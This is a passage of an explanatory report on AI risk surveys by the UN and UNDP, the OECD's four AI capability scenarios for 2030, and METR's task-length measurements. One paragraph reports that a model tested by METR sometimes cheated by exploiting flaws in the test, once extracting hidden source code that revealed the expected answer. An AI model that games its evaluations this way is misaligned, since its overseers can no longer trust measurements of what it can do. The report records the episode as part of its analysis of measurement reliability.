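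The rank of AI risk also depends on how the UN divided the list. Its definition of AI risk gave inequality, bias, conflict and misinformation as examples. But misinformation was also a separate item, ranked third, as were inequality, ranked fifth, and concentration of power through technology, ranked 19th. A respondent worried mainly about AI-made disinformation could have expressed that concern under either AI risk or misinformation. The definition of AI risk did not mention loss of control, though it was broad enough to include it.

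AI ranked in the top ten in only two regions: Eastern and South-Eastern Asia (90 respondents) and North Africa and Western Asia (71 respondents). Europe and North America had 514 respondents, so the overall ranking mostly reflects answers from outside those two regions.

Respondents to the same survey also chose when each risk would have a significant negative impact on a large portion of humanity, and 42% chose "in 1–7 years" for AI, more than for any other risk. *Inaugural Report Identifies AI, Frontier Tech as Top Risks in 2025-2031*, a summary from the sustainable development think tank IISD, based its headline on this result. A headline based on the question about importance could have said, equally accurately, that AI ranked 17th of 28 risks.

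AI ranked first for the next seven years partly because fewer respondents thought its harm had already begun. Respondents could choose only one period for each risk, and 84% chose "currently occurring" for misinformation, which left at most 16% for the next seven years. If the UN had asked which risks would be doing significant harm by 2031, whether or not they had already started, misinformation would probably have come first.

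### Readiness of international institutions

The survey asked how able multilateral institutions, such as the UN and its agencies, were to identify each risk early, make it less likely and limit the damage. It did not ask about national governments. Each respondent rated only five risks, assigned at random, so at most about 200 people rated AI. They gave an average of 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.3 across all 28 risks, and only seven risks scored lower or were listed below AI in a tie. In his preface, Secretary-General António Guterres wrote that "we remain dangerously unprepared for the risks that matter most". He may be right, but 4.1 is slightly above the middle of the scale, and the survey did not define what score would count as dangerous.

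The United Nations reports that 1,300 people from 155 countries took part in the second round, and that concern about AI and about technology-driven concentration of power "rose sharply". Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) gives the new readiness ranks for 28 risks, with 28th the least prepared. AI fell from 21st in the first round to 24th, while concentration of power ranked 22nd and cybersecurity 26th. AI's three-place fall is weak evidence that institutions are less ready, because a rank also moves when respondents change their minds about other risks. A change in who took part may also explain some of the movement.

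Changes over time are even harder to interpret for the question about timing. In 2026, 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war to affect much of humanity within one year. The first questionnaire had no one-year option, only "currently occurring" and "in 1–7 years", so the two results are not directly comparable. News coverage then blurred the distinction between timing and importance. allAfrica's *World Fears Major War More Than Any Other Global Risk* (2026), a UN News Service story, says that war rose 16 places. Xinhua identifies this as a rise in imminence, and climate inaction still ranked first in importance.

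### What the public expects

The poll for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) comes closest to a representative sample. According to UNDP's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* (2025), the polling company GeoPoll interviewed about 1,000 people in each of 21 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. It telephoned people in 19 countries, sometimes by dialling random numbers, and used quotas for age, sex and education. It used web panels in Germany and the United States. The interviews were in 36 languages. The 21 countries have 63% of the world's population, according to UNDP's *AI and Human Development* (2025).

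A random national sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so national results are much more reliable than those of the expert polls. Telephone interviews still miss people without phones, who in poor countries are probably poorer and more rural than average. The global figures are harder to interpret because India had 1,030 respondents and Comoros, with fewer than a million people, had 1,002. UNDP does not explain in its short description of its method whether it adjusts the global figures for population.

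About 20% of respondents already used AI, according to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025*. Scoop's *'Alarming' Slowdown In Human Development* reports that around 60% expected it to have a positive effect on their work and create new opportunities. In countries with low and medium human development, which UNDP measures by health, education and income, 70% expected AI to make them more productive, and two-thirds expected to use it in education, health or work within a year. Most respondents were therefore predicting the effects of something they did not yet use, and their hopes may reflect the state of local jobs and services as much as their views of AI.

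The Euronews article *Human development has slowed but AI could save us all* (Davies, 2025) led with the 60% figure. A question about respondents' own work cannot support a headline about saving everyone, but the poll is a far better guide to opinion than some of the UN's other figures. For example, the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, polled about 100 guests at a lunch on their feelings about AI and humanity. It published the results in an annex to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), where it described the poll as informal.

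Experts and the public answered different questions about AI and work, so their answers can't be compared directly. In the Pulse Check, 52% of experts were concerned or very concerned about harm to labour over 18 months, while the public's hopeful answers were about benefits to their own work. A person could expect AI to help her at work and still worry that it will put other people out of a job.

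## The OECD's four scenarios for AI capabilities in 2030

People answering the surveys said what they hoped or feared from AI, but each had to guess how capable it would become. In the OECD's scenario paper of February 2026, Hobbs and colleagues describe what the most advanced AI systems could do in 2030 if progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They conclude that the evidence available up to October 2025 is too weak to exclude any of the four scenarios.

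### How the authors built the scenarios

Hobbs drafted the paper in the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit, working closely with the AI policy staff. The team reviewed research on what AI systems can do and what drives their progress, mainly computing power ("compute"), data, better algorithms and investment. They also used standard foresight methods, such as listing the forces behind AI progress and charting the technical steps that might come next. They extrapolated recent trends in the length of tasks AI can complete, but only as a supplement.

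The authors interviewed nine technical experts. The best known are Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Álvaro Soto, Friedrik Heintz, Gopal Ramchurn, Nick Jennings and Susan Leavy work at universities in Chile, Sweden, Britain and Ireland. Hiroshi Ishiguro directs a robotics laboratory at Osaka University, and Jonas Sandbrink works for the UK's AI Security Institute. None is listed with a company affiliation, which reduces the risk of commercial bias but also means the authors did not formally interview anyone from the companies that build the most advanced systems and see them before release.

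Each expert answered eight questions, including what AI would reliably be able to do by 2030, what it would still be unable to do, and how much human involvement it would need. The last question was when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would surpass people in most relevant capabilities.

The Expert Group on AI Futures then reviewed the proposed scenarios, and the authors revised them. Russell and Bengio had taken part in the group's meetings, so its review was not a fully independent check on the interviews. Besides the comments from government delegations, the authors had input from the writers of the International AI Safety Report.

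### The AI Capability Indicators

The scenarios describe AI abilities in comparable terms by using nine scales that the OECD's education researchers released in trial form in June 2025. According to the OECD, the scales took five years to develop. Thirty-two experts wrote the technical chapters and another 25 reviewed them. The OECD's technical report also includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the trial release leaves out.

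Each scale runs from 1 to 5. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, and a level 5 system can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. On the language scale, the OECD gives keyword search as a typical level 1 task. A level 3 system reliably understands and produces correct meanings, and a level 5 system also handles style and humour and can learn any language from a small amount of data. According to the OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities*, the experts gave a system a particular level only if it consistently showed most of the capabilities described there.

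The best systems of November 2024 received only 2s and 3s. The designers put what AI had achieved on the lower levels and what it had not on the upper ones, so the best systems were likely to score near the middle. Their scores therefore don't mean that AI was about half as good as a person. The OECD accepts that many researchers may disagree with the ratings.

The nine scores come from several systems. Large language models such as GPT-4o, which ran ChatGPT at the time, earned the 3 for language. AlphaZero, a Google program that found surprising strategies in games, earned the 3 for creativity, while language models typically reached level 2. An older kind of software, which follows explicit logical rules and is very good at tasks such as planning deliveries, earned the 2 for problem solving. *From PISA to AI*, a blog post by the OECD team, puts language models at only level 1 for problem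 solving because they invent facts and their skills break down easily.

The levels are also hard to compare across scales. A level 5 creative system could write an international bestseller or design a fashion that dominates the market. The example for level 5 metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, is an assistant that must find a file named something like "eclipse" and email it to Jason. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. A 4 for creativity may therefore be a much greater achievement than a 4 for metacognition, and an average of the nine scores would mean very little.

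The evidence behind the scores varies as well. The experts examined 120 computer vision applications and found three at level 4 and none at level 5. They had no comprehensive tests for creativity, so they relied on examples of what AI had produced.

The ratings were also almost a year old when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence for the scenarios. They did not cover the more advanced "reasoning" models of 2025, which companies train to work through problems step by step. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless use the 2024 scores as the starting point for changes "from 2025". In Progress Stalls, systems that closely resemble those of 2025 therefore get exactly the scores of 2024, even though Hobbs and colleagues also report that AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after the 2024 ratings. Either the gains of 2025 were too small to raise any score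 by a full level, or nobody had yet rated them.

The table gives the 2024 scores and the highest level that AI might reach on each scale by 2030. The authors describe the 2030 scores as hypothetical.

| Ability | Late 2024 | Stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
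| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The four scenarios are unevenly spaced. Only four of the nine scores differ between Stalls and Slows, while all nine differ between Continues and Accelerates, with social interaction rising two levels.

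### Progress Stalls

In this scenario, companies have made AI easier to use and built it into more products by 2030, but the underlying systems have hardly improved since 2025. They do well on short, clearly defined tasks but lose track of what they are doing on long ones. Their memory is limited to keeping notes. People have to write detailed prompts, supply the relevant context and review the results, and in group conversations they have to adapt to the AI. Robots handle simple tasks in tightly controlled places, or harder ones after extensive training for that job.

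Progress could stall if larger models and more training in reasoning stop producing gains and nobody finds an innovation as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind modern language models. Investors could also withdraw, or governments could halt development, deliberately or by accident. The historical analogue is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose rapidly from 1930 to 1960, then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag increases sharply near the speed of sound.

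The paper's evidence for a plateau includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI marketed in 2025 as its largest model. Accounts from people involved in its development suggested that the extra size had brought smaller gains than earlier increases. Users of a website for comparing chatbots did not prefer it to an updated GPT-4o, which cost a fifteenth as much per unit of output. But GPT-4.5 did substantially better on a range of technical tests, and many users may never ask a chatbot anything difficult enough to reveal the difference.

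The main argument against this scenario is that several sources of progress would have to fail at once. Five years without a useful new algorithm would break with the past, and larger models would probably bring some improvement even if the returns were disappointing. By late 2026, AI systems were already well beyond their 2025 level, so a plateau would now have to start from a higher point.

### Progress Slows

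In the Progress Slows scenario, AI becomes a competent assistant. It can do well-defined computer work that would take a person hours or days, usually much faster, and it can reason at a researcher's level in structured fields such as mathematics. It still occasionally invents facts. People define the tasks, give detailed guidance and review important decisions. The AI struggles to learn new skills while in use, although companies can retrain it for a particular industry fairly easily. Most robots remain in places such as warehouses and laboratories.

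In this scenario, current methods mature, and developers have already made the easiest improvements. Investors see lower returns and become less willing to pay for larger models. The OECD compares this with antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s and much more slowly once they had found the ones that were easy to identify with existing methods.

Rising costs are a strong reason to expect a slowdown. Each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and few investors can pay for many more increases of that size. Training data may also get worse as AI-written text spreads across the internet.

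However, developers have been getting much more out of the same hardware. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve seven and a half times between 2025 and 2030, and developers could match a 2025 result with less than a hundredth of the compute. According to a projection cited in the paper, the five US companies with the highest capital spending would spend a total of $736 billion in 2025 and 2026. This shows that the companies expected returns, though part of the money may be for serving existing customers rather than building better models.

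### Progress Continues

In this scenario, progress between 2025 and 2030 is as remarkable as it was between 2020 and 2025. AI can complete many professional projects that would take a person about a month, such as developing software, if all the work is digital. People set the general direction and limits, within which the AI often works alone, including when it deals with other people. It can learn on the job to some extent, using very large working memories, databases of key facts and frequent automatic retraining. Robots do some complex work outside factories and warehouses, some of it involving people.

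This only requires the gains from larger models, reasoning training and new algorithms to continue at their recent rate, not to accelerate. Progress would resemble Moore's law, the pattern by which computer chips doubled in power roughly every two years for five decades.

The OECD paper cites an estimate that developers could keep increasing training compute at the recent rate until about 2030. The largest training run would then use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4's. It might need about 6 gigawatts of electricity, compared with the roughly 20 gigawatts used by all data centres in the United States. Power supply would start to limit growth around then, so the estimate supports this scenario for 2030 but not necessarily for 2035.

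The evidence against it, according to the OECD paper, is that AI still lacked reliable ways to keep learning, monitor its own reasoning and solve unfamiliar problems, and that using more compute to build larger versions of the same models might not provide them.

### Progress Accelerates

In the fastest scenario, AI matches people on most or all cognitive abilities by 2030. It can pursue a broad strategic goal, reconsider the goal when circumstances change and work with people where necessary. It can do almost any professional task on a computer, however long or complex, and it keeps improving its skills as it works. The scenario's description no longer mentions a routine need for human review. AI-guided robots do complex work in many industries, but they mostly remain worse than people in roles they weren't specifically built for.

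The extra speed comes from continued growth in models and reasoning training, combined with new breakthroughs and AI that helps develop better AI. The analogue is DNA sequencing, whose cost fell faster than a steady exponential trend between 2000 and 2020 because new methods kept replacing older ones.

Whether this scenario happens depends heavily on how much AI can speed up AI research. By 2025 AI systems had produced better algorithms for data centres, chip design and AI training. Field experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company found that coding assistants helped programmers finish tasks 26% faster, but another trial found that AI tools made experienced developers about 20% slower, even though the developers thought they were faster. These trials tested tools from early 2025 or before, so they are weak evidence about what AI can contribute now.

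A longer-lasting objection is that faster programming may not speed up overall progress. Researchers would still need electricity and compute to run experiments, and good ideas may become harder to find as they use up the easiest ones.

The four analogues show that technologies have followed each of these paths, but the OECD chose them knowing how they had turned out. Someone in 1955 who looked only at the speeds of passenger aircraft would have seen 25 years of gains and little sign of a plateau, though an engineer who understood drag could have warned of one. The paper identifies no limit for AI that is nearly as firm as the one drag places on aircraft speed.

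### The eight variants

The main scenarios assume that AI's various abilities keep improving at roughly their current rates relative to one another, so that robots, for example, go on improving more slowly than chatbots. Each scenario has two variants that relax this assumption. Six of them change between one and three scores:

- **AI as a Narrow Tool** (Stalls): AI gets better at specific kinds of problem, such as coding or supporting medical diagnoses, but the skill doesn't carry over to other work. Problem solving rises to 3.
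- **Simple AI Agents** (Stalls): AI gets better at checking its own progress and can do simple computer chores alone. Metacognition rises to 3.
- **Simple Robots** (Slows): robots can cope with clutter, distractions and changes in the weather. Both physical scores rise to 3.
- **Socially-Limited AI** (Slows): AI can analyse a social situation in writing but copes badly with a live group. Social interaction falls to 2.
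- **Forgetful AI** (Continues): AI fails at tasks that require it to remember new information for long. Memory and problem solving fall to 3, and social interaction falls to 2.
- **Digital-Only AI** (Continues): robots barely improve. Vision falls to 3 and both physical scores fall to 2.

These variants are brief but probably useful for planning. Progress Continues and Digital-Only AI have the same scores for language, problem solving and creativity, so an accountant would face much the same competition from AI in both, while a warehouse worker would face much less in Digital-Only AI.

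The two variants of Progress Accelerates, which the paper calls speculative, go further. In the AGI variant, every score is 5. Since Progress Accelerates already has 5s for all seven non-physical abilities, the only difference is that robots also catch up with people. Many people would use the term AGI even if robots still lagged behind. The OECD's indicators team writes that AGI generally means AI that matches the full range of human cognitive and social abilities. Progress Accelerates, one of the four main scenarios, already fits that description.

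The indicators are an imperfect test of general intelligence, however, because they record the best performance by any system on each scale. Nine specialised systems that each reached level 5 on a different scale would also produce a row of 5s, though none would be generally intelligent.

In the Superintelligence variant, AI outperforms the most capable people at most or all tasks. Hobbs and colleagues say it might do the same intellectual work as people but faster, more accurately or on a much larger scale, or it might do kinds of intellectual work that people cannot do at all. They think either would probably require algorithms that use data and compute much more efficiently. The seven non-physical scores become ">5", above the top of the scale, so a system slightly better than the best scientists would get the same score as one far beyond them. The one-paragraph description does not discuss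 whether people could still direct or stop such a system.

### What the experts expected

The experts described levels of performance for 2030 that matched Progress Slows and Progress Continues. All of them thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, and they had little confidence that they could predict when particular capabilities would appear. Some considered Progress Accelerates or Superintelligence plausible by 2030, and some considered a stall plausible. Others doubted that AI would reach human level even over several decades. Another view was that progress would be fairly slow until 2030 but that AI would still reach the level of Progress Accelerates in a later decade.

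The experts largely agreed that AI would improve fastest at mathematics, programming and other structured problems, because developers have plenty of good data and can check the answers automatically. They also expected AI to do more complicated digital work by itself. They expected slower progress in robotics, creativity, long-term planning and open-ended tasks with a lot of human contact, where small errors build up and success is hard to measure.

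The experts disagreed mostly about whether current methods can overcome those weaknesses. Some expected more reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, to make AI more creative, while others thought the basic design of current systems would prevent this. Some believed that AI trained on text, video and sensor data could develop a sound understanding of cause and effect in the physical world, while others thought this would take a new kind of system. An expert's answers to these questions largely determine which scenario they find likely. Continues or Accelerates is much more plausible if reinforcement learning works well outside mathematics and coding, and Slows is more plausible if it doesn't.

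The experts also said that the amount of human involvement was a design choice as well as a technical matter. The scenarios partly obscure this because, across the four narratives, people do less checking as AI becomes more capable, almost as if one caused the other. A hospital or a government could still require a person to approve every important decision in Progress Accelerates, and a careless company could remove the checks in Progress Slows.

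The paper does not report how many of the nine held each view. A count would have shown whether there was one sceptic or four, although nine people are too few for meaningful percentages.

### Why the scenarios have no probabilities

Hobbs and colleagues explain that they assigned no probabilities to the scenarios because uncertainty about the future of AI makes it difficult to forecast accurately or to say how likely each scenario is. This reason is incomplete, since people use probabilities to express uncertainty. An expert who has no idea which of four outcomes will happen can give each one 25%.

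The design of the scenarios is a better reason for not giving them probabilities. The paper notes that the four do not cover every plausible future, and that AI could follow one path for a while and then another, for example advancing rapidly until 2027 and then reaching a plateau. Probabilities for the four would therefore not have to add up to 100%, and an expert would first need a rule for assigning mixed outcomes to a scenario. The paper could have included such a rule, for instance by asking for the chance that AI reaches level 5 in problem solving by 2030, and the resulting forecast could then have been scored.

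Officials can remember four scenarios graded by speed of progress, explain them to a minister in a few minutes and test any proposal against them. The scenarios also make it harder for a government to plan only for the future it finds most comfortable. But they give little help to a minister who has to choose between policies. Suppose a labour minister can afford either to help small firms adopt existing AI tools or to prepare income support for large numbers of displaced office workers. The first makes sense if progress stalls, and the second if it accelerates. Her choice would probably depend on whether the chance of acceleration is 2% or 30%, but she can learn from the paper only that both outcomes are plausible.

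The experts' answers contained a rough ranking, with the two middle scenarios ahead of the extremes. This ranking appears near the end of the main text but not in the executive summary, which states that the experts' views agreed with the decision not to discount any scenario. Both statements are accurate, but the ranking is more useful to someone making a decision.

The paper seems to have attracted little published comment. In an Indian opinion column, *Growth trajectory of AI is highly uncertain through 2030*, Pathak (2026) contrasted it with the confident and often contradictory claims that preceded the AI summit in New Delhi that month. Pathak thought the main news was the uncertainty and the experts' low confidence. That reading is fair, and probably common when a paper describes four very different futures without ranking them.

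### From abilities to consequences

The scenarios describe what AI can do and leave readers to work out most of its effects. They contain no estimates of unemployment, economic growth, cybercrime or accidents. This keeps the paper focused and avoids many disputes. But governments mostly have to deal with the effects, and these can differ greatly for the same AI capabilities, depending for instance on how quickly firms adopt AI.

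Each scenario could have several causes, and the cause matters too. Progress might stall because the technology reaches a limit, investors panic or governments ban further development. AI systems in 2030 would look the same in all three cases, but an investor panic would leave finance ministers with a financial crisis to deal with, and a ban would require governments to enforce it and watch for other countries breaking it.

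The UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* instead has five scenarios under three speeds of progress, and separates them further by how widely people use AI, what happens to jobs and how far countries cooperate. Such scenarios are closer to the choices ministers face, but each combines more guesses, so it is less likely to happen as described.

*The OECD AI exposure measure*, a May 2026 working paper by the OECD's education researchers, compares the nine AI scores with the abilities that each occupation requires. A small gap means that AI's abilities are close to what the job demands. According to Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities*, office and administrative support had the smallest gap, followed by production, food preparation and serving, and sales. The OECD stresses that it is measuring exposure and not predicting job losses, which also depend on costs, regulation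 and employers' decisions.

The measure could be combined with the scenarios, and the OECD mentions scenarios as a possible future use. A hypothetical job might require level 4 social interaction. AI was two levels short of that in late 2024. In 2030, it would still be two levels short if progress stalled, one level short if progress slowed or continued, and above the required level if progress accelerated.

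Any such comparison is limited by the age of the scores, which describe the AI systems of November 2024. The OECD planned to update them at the beginning of 2026 and to start a monthly survey of AI experts during the year. In June 2026, the page for its *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* project listed the exposure measure but showed no new ratings, so the published scores still did not cover the reasoning models of 2025 or anything newer.

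## How the OECD's scenario numbers are calculated and how 2026 compares

In an annex, Hobbs and colleagues also project how long a task AI will be able to finish in mid-2030 under each of their four scenarios, measured by the time a human expert would need. Researchers have kept measuring task length since the paper's evidence cutoff in October 2025, so these projections are easier to check than the scores from 1 to 5.

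The annex covers seven kinds of task. Software engineering has the best data, and its projection starts from two figures from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. The best AI system could complete 137-minute tasks 50% of the time, and that task length was doubling every seven months. For difficult science questions, the length was 741 minutes and doubled every 2.5 months, while for self-driving cars it was 93 minutes and doubled every 20 months.

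### Four curves from two numbers

In the Progress Continues scenario, the doubling time stays at seven months, so after t months AI can finish software tasks of 137 × 2^(t/7) minutes. Mid-2030 is about 56 months after October 2025, or eight doublings, which gives 137 × 256 = 35,072 minutes, or 24.4 days of 24 hours. The OECD gives 24 days but doesn't state its starting month. Counting from October 2025 closely matches its figure, whereas counting from the release of GPT-5 in August 2025 would give about 30 days.

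The Progress Stalls scenario assumes one more doubling, to 274 minutes (4.6 hours), and none after that. The OECD gives 4 hours, so it seems to round down.

In Progress Slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, so the first four take 7, 9.1, 11.8 and 15.4 months, or about 43 months in total. The fifth is still under way in mid-2030. Completing n doublings takes 7 × (1.3^n − 1) / 0.3 months. Setting this equal to 56 months gives n = 4.66, and 137 minutes × 2^4.66 is about 3,470 minutes, or 2.4 days, compared with the OECD's figure of 2 days.

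In Progress Accelerates, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 70 × (1 − 0.9^n) months. This total approaches 70 as n grows, so the curve reaches infinity 70 months after the start, in August 2031. By mid-2030 it reaches about 90,600 hours, or some 45 years of full-time work for one person. The OECD gives only "more than one month" because it assumes that task length stops being a useful measure beyond that point.

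Any fixed percentage speed-up eventually produces an infinite value, so the infinite value should not be read as a prediction. The arrival date of the most dramatic scenario depends mainly on the 10% speed-up, which the OECD picked for illustration. Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% "relatively arbitrary" and note that the scenario would arrive in 2027 if each doubling were 30% faster, or in 2034 if each were 3% faster. With 30%, the curve reaches infinity after 23 months.

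The table gives the four curves in hours of human work, calculated from the OECD's inputs. The last column has the OECD's own figures.

| Scenario | Dec 2026 | Dec 2027 | Dec 2028 | Mid-2030 | OECD, mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4 hours |
| Slows | 7.9 | 16.5 | 29 | 58 | 2 days |
| Continues | 9.1 | 30 | 98 | 585 | 24 days |
| Accelerates | 9.9 | 48 | 394 | 90,600 | >1 month |

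In December 2026, the three rising curves are still close together, at about 8, 9 and 10 hours. A test result anywhere in that range would fit all three, because the usual measurement error is much larger than the gaps between them. The curves don't separate clearly until late 2027.

The figures for other tasks are harder to reproduce. Web navigation starts from 2.5 minutes and doubles every five months, which gives about 4 days after 56 months, but the OECD gives 14 days. Counting from early 2025 would give the OECD's figure, so the OECD may have used different starting dates for different tasks.

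### The length of a month

METR counts the hours a person spends working. The OECD converted these into 24-hour days and months of 730.5 hours (43,830 minutes), as if the person worked around the clock. An employee working 40 hours a week would need more than four months to work 730.5 hours. At that rate, the OECD's "24 days" for Progress Continues is nearly 15 weeks of work, and its "2 days" for Progress Slows is about a week and a half.

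As a result, the numbers for mid-2030 imply a considerably more capable system than the scenario narratives do. In Progress Continues, AI can do projects that would take a person about a month, which most readers will take to mean a working month of roughly 167 hours. The curve passes 167 hours around May 2029 and reaches the annex's longer month around August 2030.

### 137 minutes or 217

The text of the annex gives the length of tasks GPT-5 can complete at a 50% success rate as 217 minutes, while its table of inputs gives 137 minutes. The table is right, since METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the figure at around 2 hours and 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. At the time, tdo (2025) wrote the result as "2h17m" in a forum post, *tdko's Shortform*, and someone at the OECD probably misread a similar abbreviation as 217.

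The mistake did not affect the projections. The projection for Progress Continues is 24 days, and starting from 217 minutes would have given nearly 39. But anyone who takes the figure from the text will overstate GPT-5's result by 58%.

### METR's measurements since the scenarios

METR calls this task length the time horizon. To measure it, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and, for each task, averages the times of those who succeed. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the AI system's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

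On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes therefore doesn't mean that it had an even chance on every task of that length.

The first estimate after the OECD stopped collecting evidence was close to the curves: in November 2025, METR put OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes. Later results rose much faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports about five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. METR published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person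 about a working week.

| AI system | Month of estimate | 50% time horizon | Error range | Progress Continues that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Dec 2025 | about 5 hours | 1.8 to 20 hours | 2.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | Nov 2026 | about 40 hours | not reported | 8.3 hours |

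By February 2026, when the OECD published the scenarios, even the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.6 was above all four curves. The 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is nearly five times the Progress Continues figure for November. The OECD's fastest curve doesn't reach 40 hours until about November 2027.

Most of the difference comes from the doubling time. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer run. The OECD used seven months, which matches the long-run figure. A long-run average is less sensitive to a few unusual releases, but using it meant that "Progress Continues" assumed slower progress than AI was then making. With a doubling time of 135 days, the same curve would reach about 20 hours in December 2026.

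Faisal gives a current doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The OECD's Progress Accelerates curve doesn't reach that pace until 2028. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, AI would go from 40-hour tasks to the OECD's month-long tasks (730.5 hours) by early 2028. This assumes the trend holds for tasks much longer than most that METR has tested.

### How far the measurements can be trusted

METR's older set of tasks was too easy for the newest systems. When METR (2026) introduced an enlarged set in January, it acknowledged that the latest systems failed relatively few of the older tasks. With so few failures, a small change in the results can change the estimate a lot, and METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In March, METR (2026) listed only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and said the resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction.

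The full title of the November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks help with the ceiling, but METR had to estimate how long people would take on the longest ones, because it is expensive to hire several experts for a month to time a month-long task.

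Estimates of how long people take are uncertain for shorter tasks too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the older data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all systems equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Dividing 40 hours by 2.3 still leaves about 17 hours, well above the OECD's fastest curve for the end of 2026.

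Cheating is harder to correct for. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model sometimes exploited flaws in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) reports that the result depended heavily on how testers detected and treated these attempts, and that they detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model METR had tested with the same software.

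Even when time horizons are measured accurately, equal proportional increases can represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose fairly steadily with each doubling of task length. The OECD's projections for software start above 30 minutes, but the seven-month trend they rely on includes years when AI was progressing through the easier 2-to-30-minute range.

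### Clean tests and messy work

Unlike the work in most jobs, METR's older tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. METR likens the people it timed to new hires or freelancers, who know little about the project, and says AI does substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. So a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can take over an experienced employee's week of work.

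The November update included tasks that need more judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Test design still improved, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer systems such as Claude Opus 5.5.

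Companies' own data also suggest that AI handles shorter tasks in ordinary work than METR horizons imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI saw in practice and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam estimated the METR figures from scores on a general index of AI capability, so the exact ratios are uncertain. But if a ratio of 33 also applied to the OECD's scenario, its 585 hours for mid-2030 would correspond to only about 18 hours of ordinary work.

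The research group Epoch AI tried six leading systems on tasks from its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch AI's index. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that AI progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers can check answers in those fields automatically and use them to train the next system, which they can't easily do for a policy memo or a negotiation.

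The OECD's projections and METR's trend are therefore best read as estimates for checkable computer work. AI has clearly improved faster on such work than the OECD projected. It is much less certain whether the same is true of work that needs judgement, because the OECD made no separate projection for it and researchers have only recently begun to measure it systematically.

### Which descriptions 2026 has overtaken

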